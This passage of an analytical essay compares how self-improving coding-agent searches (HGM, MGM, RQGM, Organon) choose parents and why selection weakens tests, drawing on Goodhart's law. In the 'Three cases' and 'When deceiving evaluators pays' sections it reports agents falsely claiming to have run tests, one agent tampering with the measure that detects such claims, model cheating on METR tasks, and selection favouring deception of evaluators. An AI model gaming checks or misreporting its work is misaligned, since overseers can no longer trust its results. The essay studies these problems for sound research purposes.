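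A simple experiment could separate these effects by comparing HGM with an otherwise identical version that draws parents using only each agent's own passes and failures. Each version would need many runs, because the differences so far amount to two tasks.

### The cost of waiting for descendants

A new agent has no results, so HGM treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. In the example, an untested agent's draw would beat A's 42% of the time at the start of a search, however good or bad its parent was. SIFT instead uses the parent's accuracy for an untested agent.

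Until an agent has children, its clade contains only itself, so its pooled result is its own score. Its first chance to become a parent therefore still depends on the score that HGM was supposed to replace. Thompson sampling occasionally selects low-scoring agents, but an excellent improver with a low score may never write a child.

Results from descendants also arrive late, which causes problems when many agents work at once. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for better programs and rewrites its own search rules along the way. In one run, it favoured the best parent that had no children yet. Six workers started before any child was recorded, and five of seven attempts went to the same parent without improving on it. The agent then changed the rule to count children still in progress.

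Luck can also distort an agent's early scores. HGM tests each agent on randomly chosen tasks, and Fu and colleagues point out that an agent can score high because it drew easy ones. Running tests in parallel makes this worse because easy tasks tend to finish sooner, so the earliest scores are too high. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. They barely noticed the bias once an agent had more than 50 results, but in a search with 800 runs the average agent gets only about 15.

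HGM corrects good luck better than bad luck, because a lucky agent gets more tests. An agent that can solve half of all tasks has a one-in-eight chance of failing its first three. After that, its draw exceeds 50% only about 6% of the time early in the search and 2% of the time at the halfway point. HGM will then rarely test it again, so its score will probably stay too low.

### A slow parent ahead of a fast candidate

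One of Organon's tasks, ConvDiv, was to write fast code for a graphics processor. In that run, Organon rated each program by its own speed or its best child's, whichever was higher. It then detected that this rule had ranked a parent with a speed-up of 1.13x above a candidate with 2.85x, which had led to the two worst results in the batch. It reduced the weight of the children's results to 5%.

The rule would have been flawed even with perfect measurements. If a slow parent has a fast child, the rule ranks the two equally. But the fast child is available as a parent, and any further child of the slow parent starts from the slow code. A good child should therefore raise its parent's rank only to the extent that the parent is likely to produce another good child.

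HGM's pooled result has a milder version of this flaw. C's passes raise A's pooled result to 58%, although A's next child will start from code that solves 40% of the tasks. Picking A over C makes sense only if A's code is easier to improve or A is the better editor, and the pooled result doesn't separate either advantage from C's success.

The ConvDiv episode is a single case, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that their records don't show what any one revision caused. Separate language-model workers wrote all the new programs, so the episode concerns how good a program is as a starting point, not how well it edits.

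In another run, Organon used descendants' results to choose some parents by size, which is known even for programs without children. It found that all the large gains from redesigning a program had come from parents with at most about 27 kilobytes of source code, while ten redesigns of larger programs had produced no gains. It then reserved some of its choices for compact parents. But Organon found this pattern by searching its own records, and patterns found that way often disappear in new data.

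### Comparing agents to make better edits

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which Liu and colleagues built on HGM, uses logs from the archive to help write the children. It keeps HGM's method of deciding when to add an agent and which one to pick. HGM gives the editor the log of one failed task, and MGM sometimes adds a log of the same agent on another task, or of an agent from another branch on the same task. These logs already exist, so MGM needs no extra tests. It also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes it more likely that two agents have tried the same task.

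Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. A harness consists of parts that are either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs are right. Suppose a failed task needs five parts, one of which is wrong. An editor that picks one of the five at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If another failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, choosing between those two raises the chance to 50%.

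But if the two tasks failed for different reasons, comparing them misleads the editor about what to change. The paper's proof that comparisons help assumes that they are sound, and its simulations take the size of the benefit as an input. When Liu and colleagues set the benefit to zero, MGM did about as well as HGM.

The experiments gave HGM and MGM 200 task runs and 24 new agents each:

| Version | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot (60-task subset) |
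|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| MGM | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| MGM without comparing tasks | – | 79.7% |
| MGM without comparing agents | – | 74.6% |

MGM leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench, but its 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to attribute to chance. Its Polyglot agent also transferred better, scoring 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs. The version of MGM that compares tasks but not agents scored below HGM, which makes no comparisons, so differences of a few points between these runs are weak evidence that one method is better.

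If the Polyglot result holds up, giving the editor better evidence may matter more than choosing a better parent. HGM beat DGM by about 3 points on each benchmark, but that comparison used different language models and a larger budget, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable.

Comparing agents also makes it harder to judge parents by their descendants. If only one of the two agents solved the shared task, MGM edits the one that failed, even if HGM's rule had picked the other as the parent. The child's results then count toward the failed agent's clade. If the child does well because of an idea from the successful agent, MGM still becomes more likely to pick the failed agent as a parent.

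## How selection weakens the test

Choosing parents by score relies on a correlation between score and improving ability that someone measured or assumed before the search began. This is true whether the breeder scores a program, its edits or its descendants. Selection changes which programs exist, so the correlation may be much lower among those that remain.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which goes back to a remark that Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

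- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors.
- *Extremal*: selection moves the population into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes to raise the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal.
- *Adversarial*: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the measure.

### Lucky top scorers

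The regressional variant can arise from chance variation in the scores alone. Suppose 30 agents would each solve exactly 40% of all coding tasks, and a breeder tests each on its own random sample of 50. On average, the top scorer will solve about 54% of its sample. On a fresh sample it would solve about 40%, because its lead was due entirely to chance.

Real searches show a milder form of this. Fu and colleagues also ran SIFT with a smaller coding model, Qwen3-30B. The best score on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search rose 22 points, from 16% to 38%. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, the selected agent scored 31.1%, only 11 points above the starting agent's 20.0%. The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the gain on the other 175 was probably smaller still. Some of the shortfall may come from edits that happened to suit those 50 tasks rather than from luck in the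 test runs.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional variant, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. This discount moves scores towards the average, and moves them further when they are based on fewer tasks. HGM's cautious estimates have a similar effect when it chooses the final agent.

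But if every agent takes the same number of tasks, the correction shrinks all their leads by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking. The breeder then has a realistic estimate of the top scorer's ability but still picks the same agent.

Luck makes the winners look better than they are, but it doesn't change the correlation across the whole population. That correlation falls only if the population changes.

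### A narrower range of scores

Suppose six programs improve their children by these amounts:

| Program's score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of its children | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation between score and gain is 0.92. If the breeder keeps only the top three programs, the correlation among them is zero. The programs themselves haven't changed, but most of the original correlation came from the contrast between weak and strong programs, and the breeder has removed the weak ones.

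Statisticians call this range restriction. If a straight line describes the relationship, with equal scatter around it at every score, the correlation after selection is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation before selection and u is the standard deviation of the scores after selection divided by the standard deviation before it. For normally distributed scores, keeping the top 20% gives u = 0.47. A correlation of 0.6 then falls to 0.33.

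Each further round of selection on the same scores therefore achieves less. At a correlation of 0.6, keeping the best fifth raises the target's average by 0.84 standard deviations. Keeping the best fifth of those adds only another 0.45. The test is still as good as before at removing weak programs, so a low correlation among the survivors doesn't show that the test was useless from the start.

New edits make scores vary again, but the correlation between score and improving ability recovers only if the edits that change a program's score also change its improving ability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a model in which a measure and a goal are correlated only because they share a cause. In a coding agent, that cause might be the quality of its file-editing tools. Suppose tool quality has a variance of 3, and score and improving ability each equal tool quality plus independent variation with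 a variance of 1. The correlation is then 3/4. Once every surviving line has the same excellent tools, the correlation is zero, even if scores still vary widely for other reasons.

Breeding also shifts the range of scores, which can lead to the extremal variant. Suppose a program's gain rises by 1 point for every 10 points of its score until the score reaches 40, then stays at 4 points. In a first population scoring between 10 and 40, score and gain correlate perfectly. Once breeding has lifted all programs above 40, choosing the higher scorer brings no benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.

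### High scores without the ability

A program may also raise its score in ways unrelated to its ability to make improvements. Suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 5 points and a test measures it exactly, except that one program in 1,000 exploits a flaw that adds 40 points to its score and nothing to its ability. Score and ability still correlate at 0.97 across the whole population. The table shows what happens when a breeder picks the top scorer.

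| Programs tested | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Top scorer's ability above average | The same with a flawless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7.5 | 19.3 |

Testing 1,000 programs gives a worse result than testing 100. With 10,000 programs, about ten exploit the flaw, and the top scorer is the best of those ten.

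The error in this example is rare but very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how likely such extreme errors are. It calls Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that extreme values of the goal matter too. If one program in 1,000 were a breakthrough worth 40 points, the top scorers would include breakthroughs as well as cheats.

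The effect on later generations depends on the flaw. If all children inherit it and it gives each of them the same 40 points, the test ranks them by ability again, and the only loss is the better programs the breeder discarded. If the flaw lets a program pass every task, all the children score 100% and the test can't rank them.

The example also assumes that programs find the flaw by accident, at a constant rate. In a seed AI, parent programs write their children, so they can aim edits directly at the score. This is where the causal variant applies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answers to questions. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information. A model that learns to score answers may then reward length, and selecting on its scores produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, a model manipulates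 the measure. According to the paper, the models of the time were probably too weak to do this, but stronger models might one day.

### Three cases

Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). According to Sakana AI, some agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not. The researchers then used DGM to try to reduce these false claims, scoring agents on how often they made them. Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem, but one agent got a perfect score by interfering with how the measure detected false claims, which its instructions had forbidden. A search based only on the score would have ranked this agent first. The researchers noticed the interference because DGM keeps a record of every change.

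How cheating is scored can greatly change a program's measured fitness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours or at over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust, and the model did not come from a breeding experiment. But two breeders who scored cheating differently could have given the same program fitness values that differ by a factor of more than 24.

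A test can also reward the wrong thing when nobody cheats. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. To pass such a problem, an agent has to match an incidental detail that the tests require. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, so a model may pass by reproducing a memorized solution.

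Faulty problems distort comparisons most among the best agents. If the leading agents all solve the 362 problems outside the audit, they each score at least 72.4%, and any difference between their scores comes from the 138 audited problems, most of which have faulty tests. A weak agent's score depends mostly on problems outside the audit, so a correlation measured early in a search would not reveal this distortion. The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run scored 61.4%, below the 72.4% threshold.

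### When deceiving evaluators pays

People who judge programs can be manipulated too. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models this by treating a program's fitness, or allocated resources, as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

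Harris proves that under the conditions of his convergence theorem (η-locking and an upper limit on fitness), selection then drives both parts to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 8 units and deception up to 3, average fitness converges to 11, the highest reachable total. Neither part can exceed its maximum, so the total can approach 11 only if capability approaches 8 and deception approaches 3.

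The result assumes that capability and deception are independent. If deception takes effort that would otherwise go into capability, a program might have either 8 units of capability and no deception, or 6 units of capability and 3 of deception. Selection favours the second combination, whose total is higher, so the evaluators get programs that are both less capable and more deceptive. The result also assumes that deception gains programs resources on average. If evaluators catch it often enough that deceptive programs lose resources on average, selection favours honesty by the same mathematics.

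Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as benchmark results, instead of human judgment. He expects this to remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators, but not the pressure to exploit the criteria.

The three cases show that limit. DGM measured false claims automatically, but the agent got around the measure. SWE-bench's tests are also automatic, and many of them are wrong. METR could report the lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol only because it treated some apparent successes as cheating. A breeder who relied entirely on an automatic check that passed those attempts would have only the higher figure.

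People could audit the programs that do well on an automatic test. If an audit removed nine in ten of the programs that exploit the flaw shown in the earlier table, the top scorer out of 1,000 would be 14.7 points above average in ability instead of 6.8. But the only exploiting programs left to breed would be those that escaped the audit. If their children inherit whatever let them escape, selection again favours deceiving human evaluators, which the objective criteria were supposed to prevent.

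### Changing the test as programs improve

A breeder can also keep changing the test. New tasks can separate programs that have all mastered the old ones, and programs can no longer gain by exploiting a flaw in a task once that task is gone. The test and the programs *coevolve* if the programs' results determine how the test changes and the test determines which programs breed.

Coevolution can fail if the new tasks are so hard that every program fails them, because selection can't distinguish between programs with the same score. It can also cycle. Suppose the test first concentrates on skill A, then moves to skill B when most programs have mastered A. Selection no longer rewards A, so programs gradually lose it while learning B. Tasks that require A then become hard again, the test returns to them, and the cycle repeats. Each generation does well on the current test, yet later generations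 are no better overall than earlier ones. To detect this, the breeder needs a fixed set of tasks that plays no part in selection.

### A growing benchmark for proofs

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, evolved agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Few settings are more favourable to objective criteria. The agents can rewrite their own workflow, prompts and tools, but not the code that scores them. That code checks every finished proof itself, rejects proofs with gaps, and reverses any tampering with its files.

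The benchmark always has 76 problems. At the start these were 27 easy lemmas, 46 problems of mixed difficulty from a collection called miniF2F, and 3 from the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. The starting agent solves about half of the easy lemmas, 18% of the miniF2F problems and practically none of the Putnam problems, so almost every early agent would have scored zero on a benchmark of Putnam problems alone.

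After each generation, if the best agent solves more than 30% of the benchmark, the system replaces up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. The new problems come from the next level if the best agent solves at least 70% of the current level, and from the current level otherwise.

Scores from different generations are then no longer comparable, so the system reruns the best agent on the new benchmark. If that agent scored 40% before and 32% now, the system multiplies all scores on the new benchmark by a further factor of 1.25. By the end, the combined factor had reached 3.17.

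This adjustment relies on the top-scoring agent, which was probably lucky. If the agent scored 40% and 4 of those percentage points were luck, it would score about 36% on an equally hard benchmark. The factor would then rise by 11% even though the new benchmark was no harder, and new agents would get too much credit compared with older ones in the archive.

Li and colleagues compared this run with one in which the benchmark stayed the same. Both lasted 15 generations. They tested selected agents on 244 miniF2F problems that neither search had used:

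| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% |
| Fixed benchmark, two highest scorers | 32.0% and 26.6% |
| Growing benchmark, generation 2 | 38.9% |
| Growing benchmark, generation 15 | 45.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker selection on the fixed benchmark. Once the agents tested on it had mastered a stable group of problems, later edits mostly produced variants of the same solutions.

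Luck probably explains part of the 13-point difference. The comparison covers nine agents from the growing benchmark and only two from the fixed one, and picking the best of nine benefits more from luck than picking the best of two. With 244 problems, though, this should account for no more than about 3 points. A bigger problem is that each method had only one run. By generation 2, the growing benchmark's agents had already reached 38.9%, almost 7 points above the best agent from the fixed benchmark, even though the growing benchmark was then at most 11% harder than at the start by the system's own measure. That early lead probably came from a good edit that could as easily have turned up in the other run.

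Even a perfect checker affects which designs survive. Several agents tried to break theorems into smaller lemmas, prove these separately and combine them. They earned nothing for the lemmas they proved if they failed to combine them into a full proof. Selection mostly favoured agents that wrote a whole proof and repaired it using Lean's error messages. This test could not have detected any later benefit from splitting up theorems.

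### A reviewer that evolves with the coder

Many tasks have no checker like Lean, so *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (RQGM) evolves the evaluators too. It builds on HGM's search, but each program in the archive contains a coder, a reviewer that judges the coder's work, and a meta-agent that can edit both.

The coder and reviewer can drift together towards a standard that nobody else shares. RQGM guards against this by dividing the search into periods. Within a period, one frozen reviewer judges all coders, while new reviewers compete on a fixed set of code changes known to have been accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best new reviewer replaces the current one only if it does better on this set.

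RQGM then deletes all of the old reviewer's verdicts from the search. If a coder passed 6 of 10 benchmark tests and the old reviewer approved 9 of 10 of its patches, the deletion lowers its pooled result from 75% to 60%. The deletions had a lasting effect on which programs ranked highest. When the researchers kept the old verdicts, the ranking hardly changed after a new reviewer took over, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings before and after.

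On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the best coder from RQGM passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks. The best coder from a similar search without the evolving reviewer passed 75.0%. Each method had one run. The published pass rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 112, so the 7.1-point difference is apparently eight attempts, with a standard error of about 5.5 points if the attempts are independent. On Polyglot, RQGM led by three tasks out of 166. RQGM both added a reviewer and let it evolve, so these comparisons don't show whether a good reviewer that never changed would have helped as much.

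Another experiment kept the same evaluator but changed the task. Agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and RQGM placed larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. The researchers then tested the agents on designing rewards for jumping. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without them. If obstacles made no difference, both failures would fall in the group without them 22% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that they helped.

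In the experiments on scientific papers, a reviewer bred without RQGM's safeguards accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. RQGM rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that its own previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions, though it was less accurate than the lenient one. But RQGM's reward penalises accepting an AI-written paper even if the paper is good. Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewers read the AI-written ones.

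How well a program appears to do can depend almost entirely on who judges it. One fixed reviewer accepted between 1% and 5% of the papers from three bred writers, while another accepted between 64% and 86% of them.

RQGM's agent for writing mathematical proofs may have adapted to RQGM's own grader, which evolved in the same search. Three graders, including that one, gave the agent's proofs an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people. Without RQGM's grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, which implies that RQGM's grader gave the agent about 4.9 points and the human-designed pipeline about 4.0. With apparently only 20 proofs per grader, this gap could be chance, but we would also expect it if the agent had adapted to the grader that selected it.

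Testing reviewers against a fixed set of human verdicts limits this kind of drift, but RQGM also selects reviewers by their results on that set. The winning reviewer's score is therefore probably partly luck, and later reviewers may adapt to the set's peculiarities. Even a reviewer that agrees perfectly with the human verdicts can be poor at recognising which coders will have good descendants, because the verdicts are only about the patches.

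## How to measure a test's power to pick good parents

In 2007, the Seed AI blog's author proposed comparing tests by a "fitness test of a fitness test", under which the best test is the one that produces new Masters most often. In the rules of *12:50, press Return*, a Master is a program that set a record and then wrote a program that broke it. Counting Masters over time also penalises slow tests, which score fewer programs per hour.

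Some very simple tests show that it isn't sufficient for high scorers to write even higher scorers, as the author had hoped.

### Records without intelligence

If a test gives every program the same score, no program ever beats the first one, so there are no Masters. The author had noticed this case, and the rule correctly rejects such a test.

Random scores do better. The i-th program beats all earlier ones with probability 1/i, because each of the first i programs is equally likely to have the highest score. The expected number of records in 1,000 trials is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. If the current record holder writes all the new programs, every record after the first creates a Master, for an average of about 6.5. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the same sum to show how many useless changes a self-improving system would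 accept if it adopted every change that raised a noisy score.

The 2007 experiment reached a "third generation Master", which requires at least four record scores, counting the seed's own. If scores were random, the expected number of records would reach four after only 31 programs.

Under random scoring, new records soon become rare, and the second thousand programs add only 0.7 on average. A test that kept producing Masters at a steady rate would overtake random scoring. But a good test may also produce few records. If the first program solves 12 of 60 tasks, later programs can set at most 48 more records. Adding a random fraction of a point to every score would make this test slightly worse but produce more records. For example, a hundred programs that all solve 30 tasks would set about five records among themselves instead of one.

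The most damaging example is a test that scores a program by the largest number stored in its memory. If each program copies itself and adds 1 to the number, every child sets a new record, and parents' and children's scores correlate perfectly, although no program has become more intelligent. Subtracting the parent's score from the child's doesn't expose the problem if each program doubles the number instead, because the gain then also rises in proportion to the parent's score.

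This test passes the rule because the breeder uses the same score to choose parents and to judge their children. To avoid that, the breeder has to judge the children on an *independent criterion*, a measure of quality not used in selection.

The author saw the danger of trivial tests and suggested that every test might have to start with a kernel of real tasks, such as compressing a string or predicting a number sequence. That would stop programs that can only increase a number, but only if the kernel continues to affect the ranking. If the kernel is worth up to 10 points and the stored number is added to it, the kernel hardly affects the ranking once the stored numbers reach the thousands. Requiring every program to pass the kernel first would keep out incompetent programs, but those that passed would still compete on the stored number.

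The breeder would do better to remove the kernel from the test and use it only as the independent criterion for judging the children. A test that rewards stored numbers would then fail, because the children of the programs that score highest on it would be no better at compression or prediction than other programs' children.

This matters even more for the author's other suggestion, to evolve the test together with the programs. Selecting tests for how many Masters they produce favours tests like the stored number. The Red Queen Gödel Machine checks its evolving reviewers against fixed verdicts for a similar reason.

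### Choosing the independent criterion

The criterion should use different tasks from the test, but that alone doesn't make it independent. Chen and colleagues show that errors shared by the test's grader and the criterion's grader also distort the result. Suppose selection raises the test's scores by 10 points through an irrelevant feature, such as longer answers, and the criterion's grader rewards that feature half as strongly. The criterion then overstates the real gain by 5 points, no matter how many new tasks it contains.

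In one self-play experiment, a model judging its own answers accepted 72% of them at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so using another company's model as the judge would not have been enough. If the test relies on a language model's judgment, the safest criterion is one that a program can check by running something.

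The criterion should also be close to what the breeder ultimately wants. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared three agents from one line of descent on weather forecasting and on optimising a physics engine, neither of which was used for selection. The gains carried over to these tasks. This is good evidence that the search had improved the agents in general, but three agents are far too few to estimate how well the selection score identifies good parents.

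For a seed AI, the obvious criterion is skill at improving AI systems. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives an agent ten research repositories and asks it to improve the training algorithm in each. The agent never sees the evaluation. The existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0. The average score was 0.166, and the best system reached 0.250.

Scores bunched so closely would make it hard to tell good parents from bad ones. Many agents also avoided the actual problem, as 141 of the 263 submissions that changed anything did not touch how the model learns. Each task allows four hours for writing code and twelve for running it, so testing 425 children on all ten tasks could take 68,000 hours. A breeder could first try such a test on a dozen programs. If their scores hardly differ, an easier test will give more information, even if it is less relevant.

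### Giving every parent the same chance

The breeder first picks parents from the whole range of test scores, including programs that a normal search would discard. One way is to divide the range into five bands and pick 17 programs at random from each, for a total of 85.

Drawing evenly from the bands gives the sample a larger share of very weak and very strong programs than the population has, which raises the correlation. If the scores' standard deviation is 1.5 times as large in the sample as in the population, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.43. The larger correlation is easier to detect, but the breeder has to convert it back to the population value with the range-restriction formula before using it to predict the results of an ordinary search.

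Each parent then writes the same number of children, say five, with the same language model, number of tokens and time limit. Some children won't run. Leaving them out would favour parents that write many broken children and a few good ones. In a later experiment by He on agents revising their own instructions, a broken edit counted as the unchanged parent. This is a sensible rule, because a breeder whose new child doesn't work still has the parent. The share of broken children is worth reporting separately.

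The breeder scores all children on the independent criterion without knowing which parent wrote them, because even with automatic grading, people decide whether to repeat a crashed run or extend a time limit, and they may be more generous to the children of a promising parent. The parents' own reports can't replace this scoring. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results they read as improvements had beaten the run's best so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements.

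The breeder also tests each parent on the criterion in a new run. Its measured gain is its children's average score minus the parent's score from this run.

All these choices should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a breeder who can choose among several criteria and several ways of treating broken children will probably find some combination that makes a favourite test look good. The analysis plan for that later experiment was written before its data were collected, and was published with a dated digital fingerprint of each version.

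### Separating the editor from the code

Even after subtracting the inherited level, a large gain could mean either that the parent is good at improving programs or that its own code is easy to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two programs both score zero, but any editor would gain 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. If each program edits only itself, the second looks like a much better editor, although both edit equally well. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the two programs never edit the same code.

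The solution is to give different editors identical copies of one program and the same budget. Chen and colleagues call this a *swap test*. They describe one on a system called MetaRSI, in which an updated editor raised the program's score by 7.2 points and the original editor raised it by 4.9. In a similar test of the AI research agents mentioned above, the evolved agent's runs ended at 0.780 and a human-designed agent's runs ended at 0.782. The evolved agent's developers called this result inconclusive.

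Few studies compare an earlier and a later version of a self-improving system from identical starting points with matched budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have a better procedure for making improvements, but only 4 made this comparison.

A breeder choosing parents needs to measure how much each program gains from editing its own code, because this is what will happen in the search. The swap test shows how much of that gain comes from skill at editing. If a test predicts gains only because it gives high scores to programs whose code is easy to improve, its advantage may disappear once the easy improvements are gone. Using several common programs in the swap test makes the result less dependent on any one that happens to suit a particular editor.

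### Three ways to compare tests

Once every parent has a measured gain, the breeder can calculate the rank correlation between the test scores and the gains. A single extreme gain can't dominate this correlation, but mistakes at the bottom of the ranking, which do no harm, count as much as mistakes at the top.

A breeder who picks only one parent may care more about the loss from picking the one with the highest test score, which is the best available parent's gain minus the chosen parent's gain. The third statistic, realised gain per unit of compute, divides the chosen parent's gain by all the compute used to obtain it, including the compute used to test the programs that were not chosen.

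These statistics can disagree. Suppose six parents have gains of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 points. Test X ranks them correctly except that it swaps the top two. Test Y ranks the best parent first but puts the others in almost random order. Test X takes 10 task runs per parent and test Y takes 60. Writing and scoring the chosen parent's children takes the equivalent of another 300 runs.

| Method | Rank correlation | Gain of chosen parent | Loss | Task runs | Gain per 1,000 runs |
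|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test X | 0.94 | 4 | 4 | 360 | 11.1 |
| Test Y | 0.09 | 8 | 0 | 660 | 12.1 |
| Random choice | 0 on average | 3 on average | 5 on average | 300 | 10.0 |

Test X has a much higher correlation than test Y, but test Y gives slightly more gain per run. If test Y took 100 runs per parent instead of 60, its gain per 1,000 runs would fall to 8.9, and the breeder would do better to choose parents at random and use the saved runs for more children.

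*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives a practical example of the loss, although it involves choosing between finished solutions rather than parents. When agents made eight attempts at a task, picking the attempt with the best development score improved the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick. Picking the attempt with the best hidden score would have gained about twice as much, so the loss was also about 6 points. Picking by the agents' own forecasts achieved 41% of the possible gain, compared with 50% for the development score on the same attempts.

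The loss is easy to overestimate, because the parent that appears best was probably lucky. If 100 parents were equally good and luck gave each measured gain a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear 7.5 points better than average. The breeder would then report a large loss even though no test could have done better. To avoid this, the breeder can use some of each parent's children to identify the best parent, then measure that parent's gain on its other children. The breeder should also average the loss over many random groups of, say, ten parents, because the test's top choice in a single group is weak evidence of how well the test chooses.

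The main difficulty in measuring gain per unit of compute is deciding what to count. Chen and colleagues include calls to the evaluator, failed candidates and human work. Ren and colleagues recommend tracking performance over successive rounds under a limit on total resources, instead of comparing only final scores. A quick test that finds small gains immediately may look best under a small limit but worse under a large one.

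### How many parents

The usual way to plan for a correlation r is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For n parents, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For that, z must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.3 gives z = 0.31, so

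n = (2.8/0.31)² + 3 ≈ 85

A rank correlation needs a few more parents. Distinguishing a test with a correlation of 0.3 from one with 0.5 takes far more, because the two values of z differ by only 0.24 and both are uncertain. If the tests use separate groups of parents, each group needs about 276.

If 85 parents write five children each, and every child attempts 60 tasks, scoring one generation takes 25,500 task runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's comparison with its rivals gave each search 800 runs, so the measurement needs as much testing as about 32 of those searches. In *Beneath the Surface*, the closest experiment so far to this protocol, Wang and colleagues gave 16 parents three children each. The final tests alone took about 12,000 runs, because every program attempted each task eight times. A task run cost between $0.64 and $1.11, and at those prices 25,500 runs would cost $16,000 to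 $28,000.

Even this budget is optimistic, because 85 parents are enough only if the correlation is still 0.3 after luck adds noise to the measured gains. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for parents' true average gains, 6 points among children of the same parent, and 4 points for luck in each 60-task score. The table shows what it would take to detect a correlation of 0.3 between test score and true gain.

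| What the parents edit | Children per parent | Parents needed | Task runs on the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own code | 5 | 341 | 123,000 |
| Their own code | 2 | 492 | 89,000 |
| One common program | 5 | 186 | 56,000 |
| One common program | 2 | 337 | 40,000 |

If parents edit their own code, the breeder has to subtract each parent's score from its child's, and the parent's score is also partly luck. In the swap test, all parents edit the same program, so they start from the same level and the breeder can skip this step. The swap test therefore requires less testing and measures editing skill better, provided that parents differ as much on it as they do when editing their own code.

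The table also shows that task runs are more informative when spread across more parents with fewer children each. But there may not be enough parents, because a search of DGM's size produces only about 40 working programs, and close relatives among them add less information than independent ones.

### Cheaper designs

Comparing tests on the same parents reduces the work the most. Writing and scoring the children takes the most work, and the breeder has to do it only once. Giving the same 85 parents another 60-task test adds 5,100 runs. Luck in the children's scores also affects both tests' correlations in a similar way, so much of it cancels in the comparison. If the two tests' scores correlate at 0.7, about 100 parents are enough to distinguish correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 276 per test if each test used different parents.

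A laboratory could publish such a set of parents with their measured gains, and anyone with an idea for a new test could try it on them. But the more tests people tried on the same set, the more likely it would be that one did well by luck. If 100 worthless tests with independent results were tried on 85 parents, the best would show a correlation of about 0.27 with the gains. The winning test would therefore need to be confirmed on new parents.

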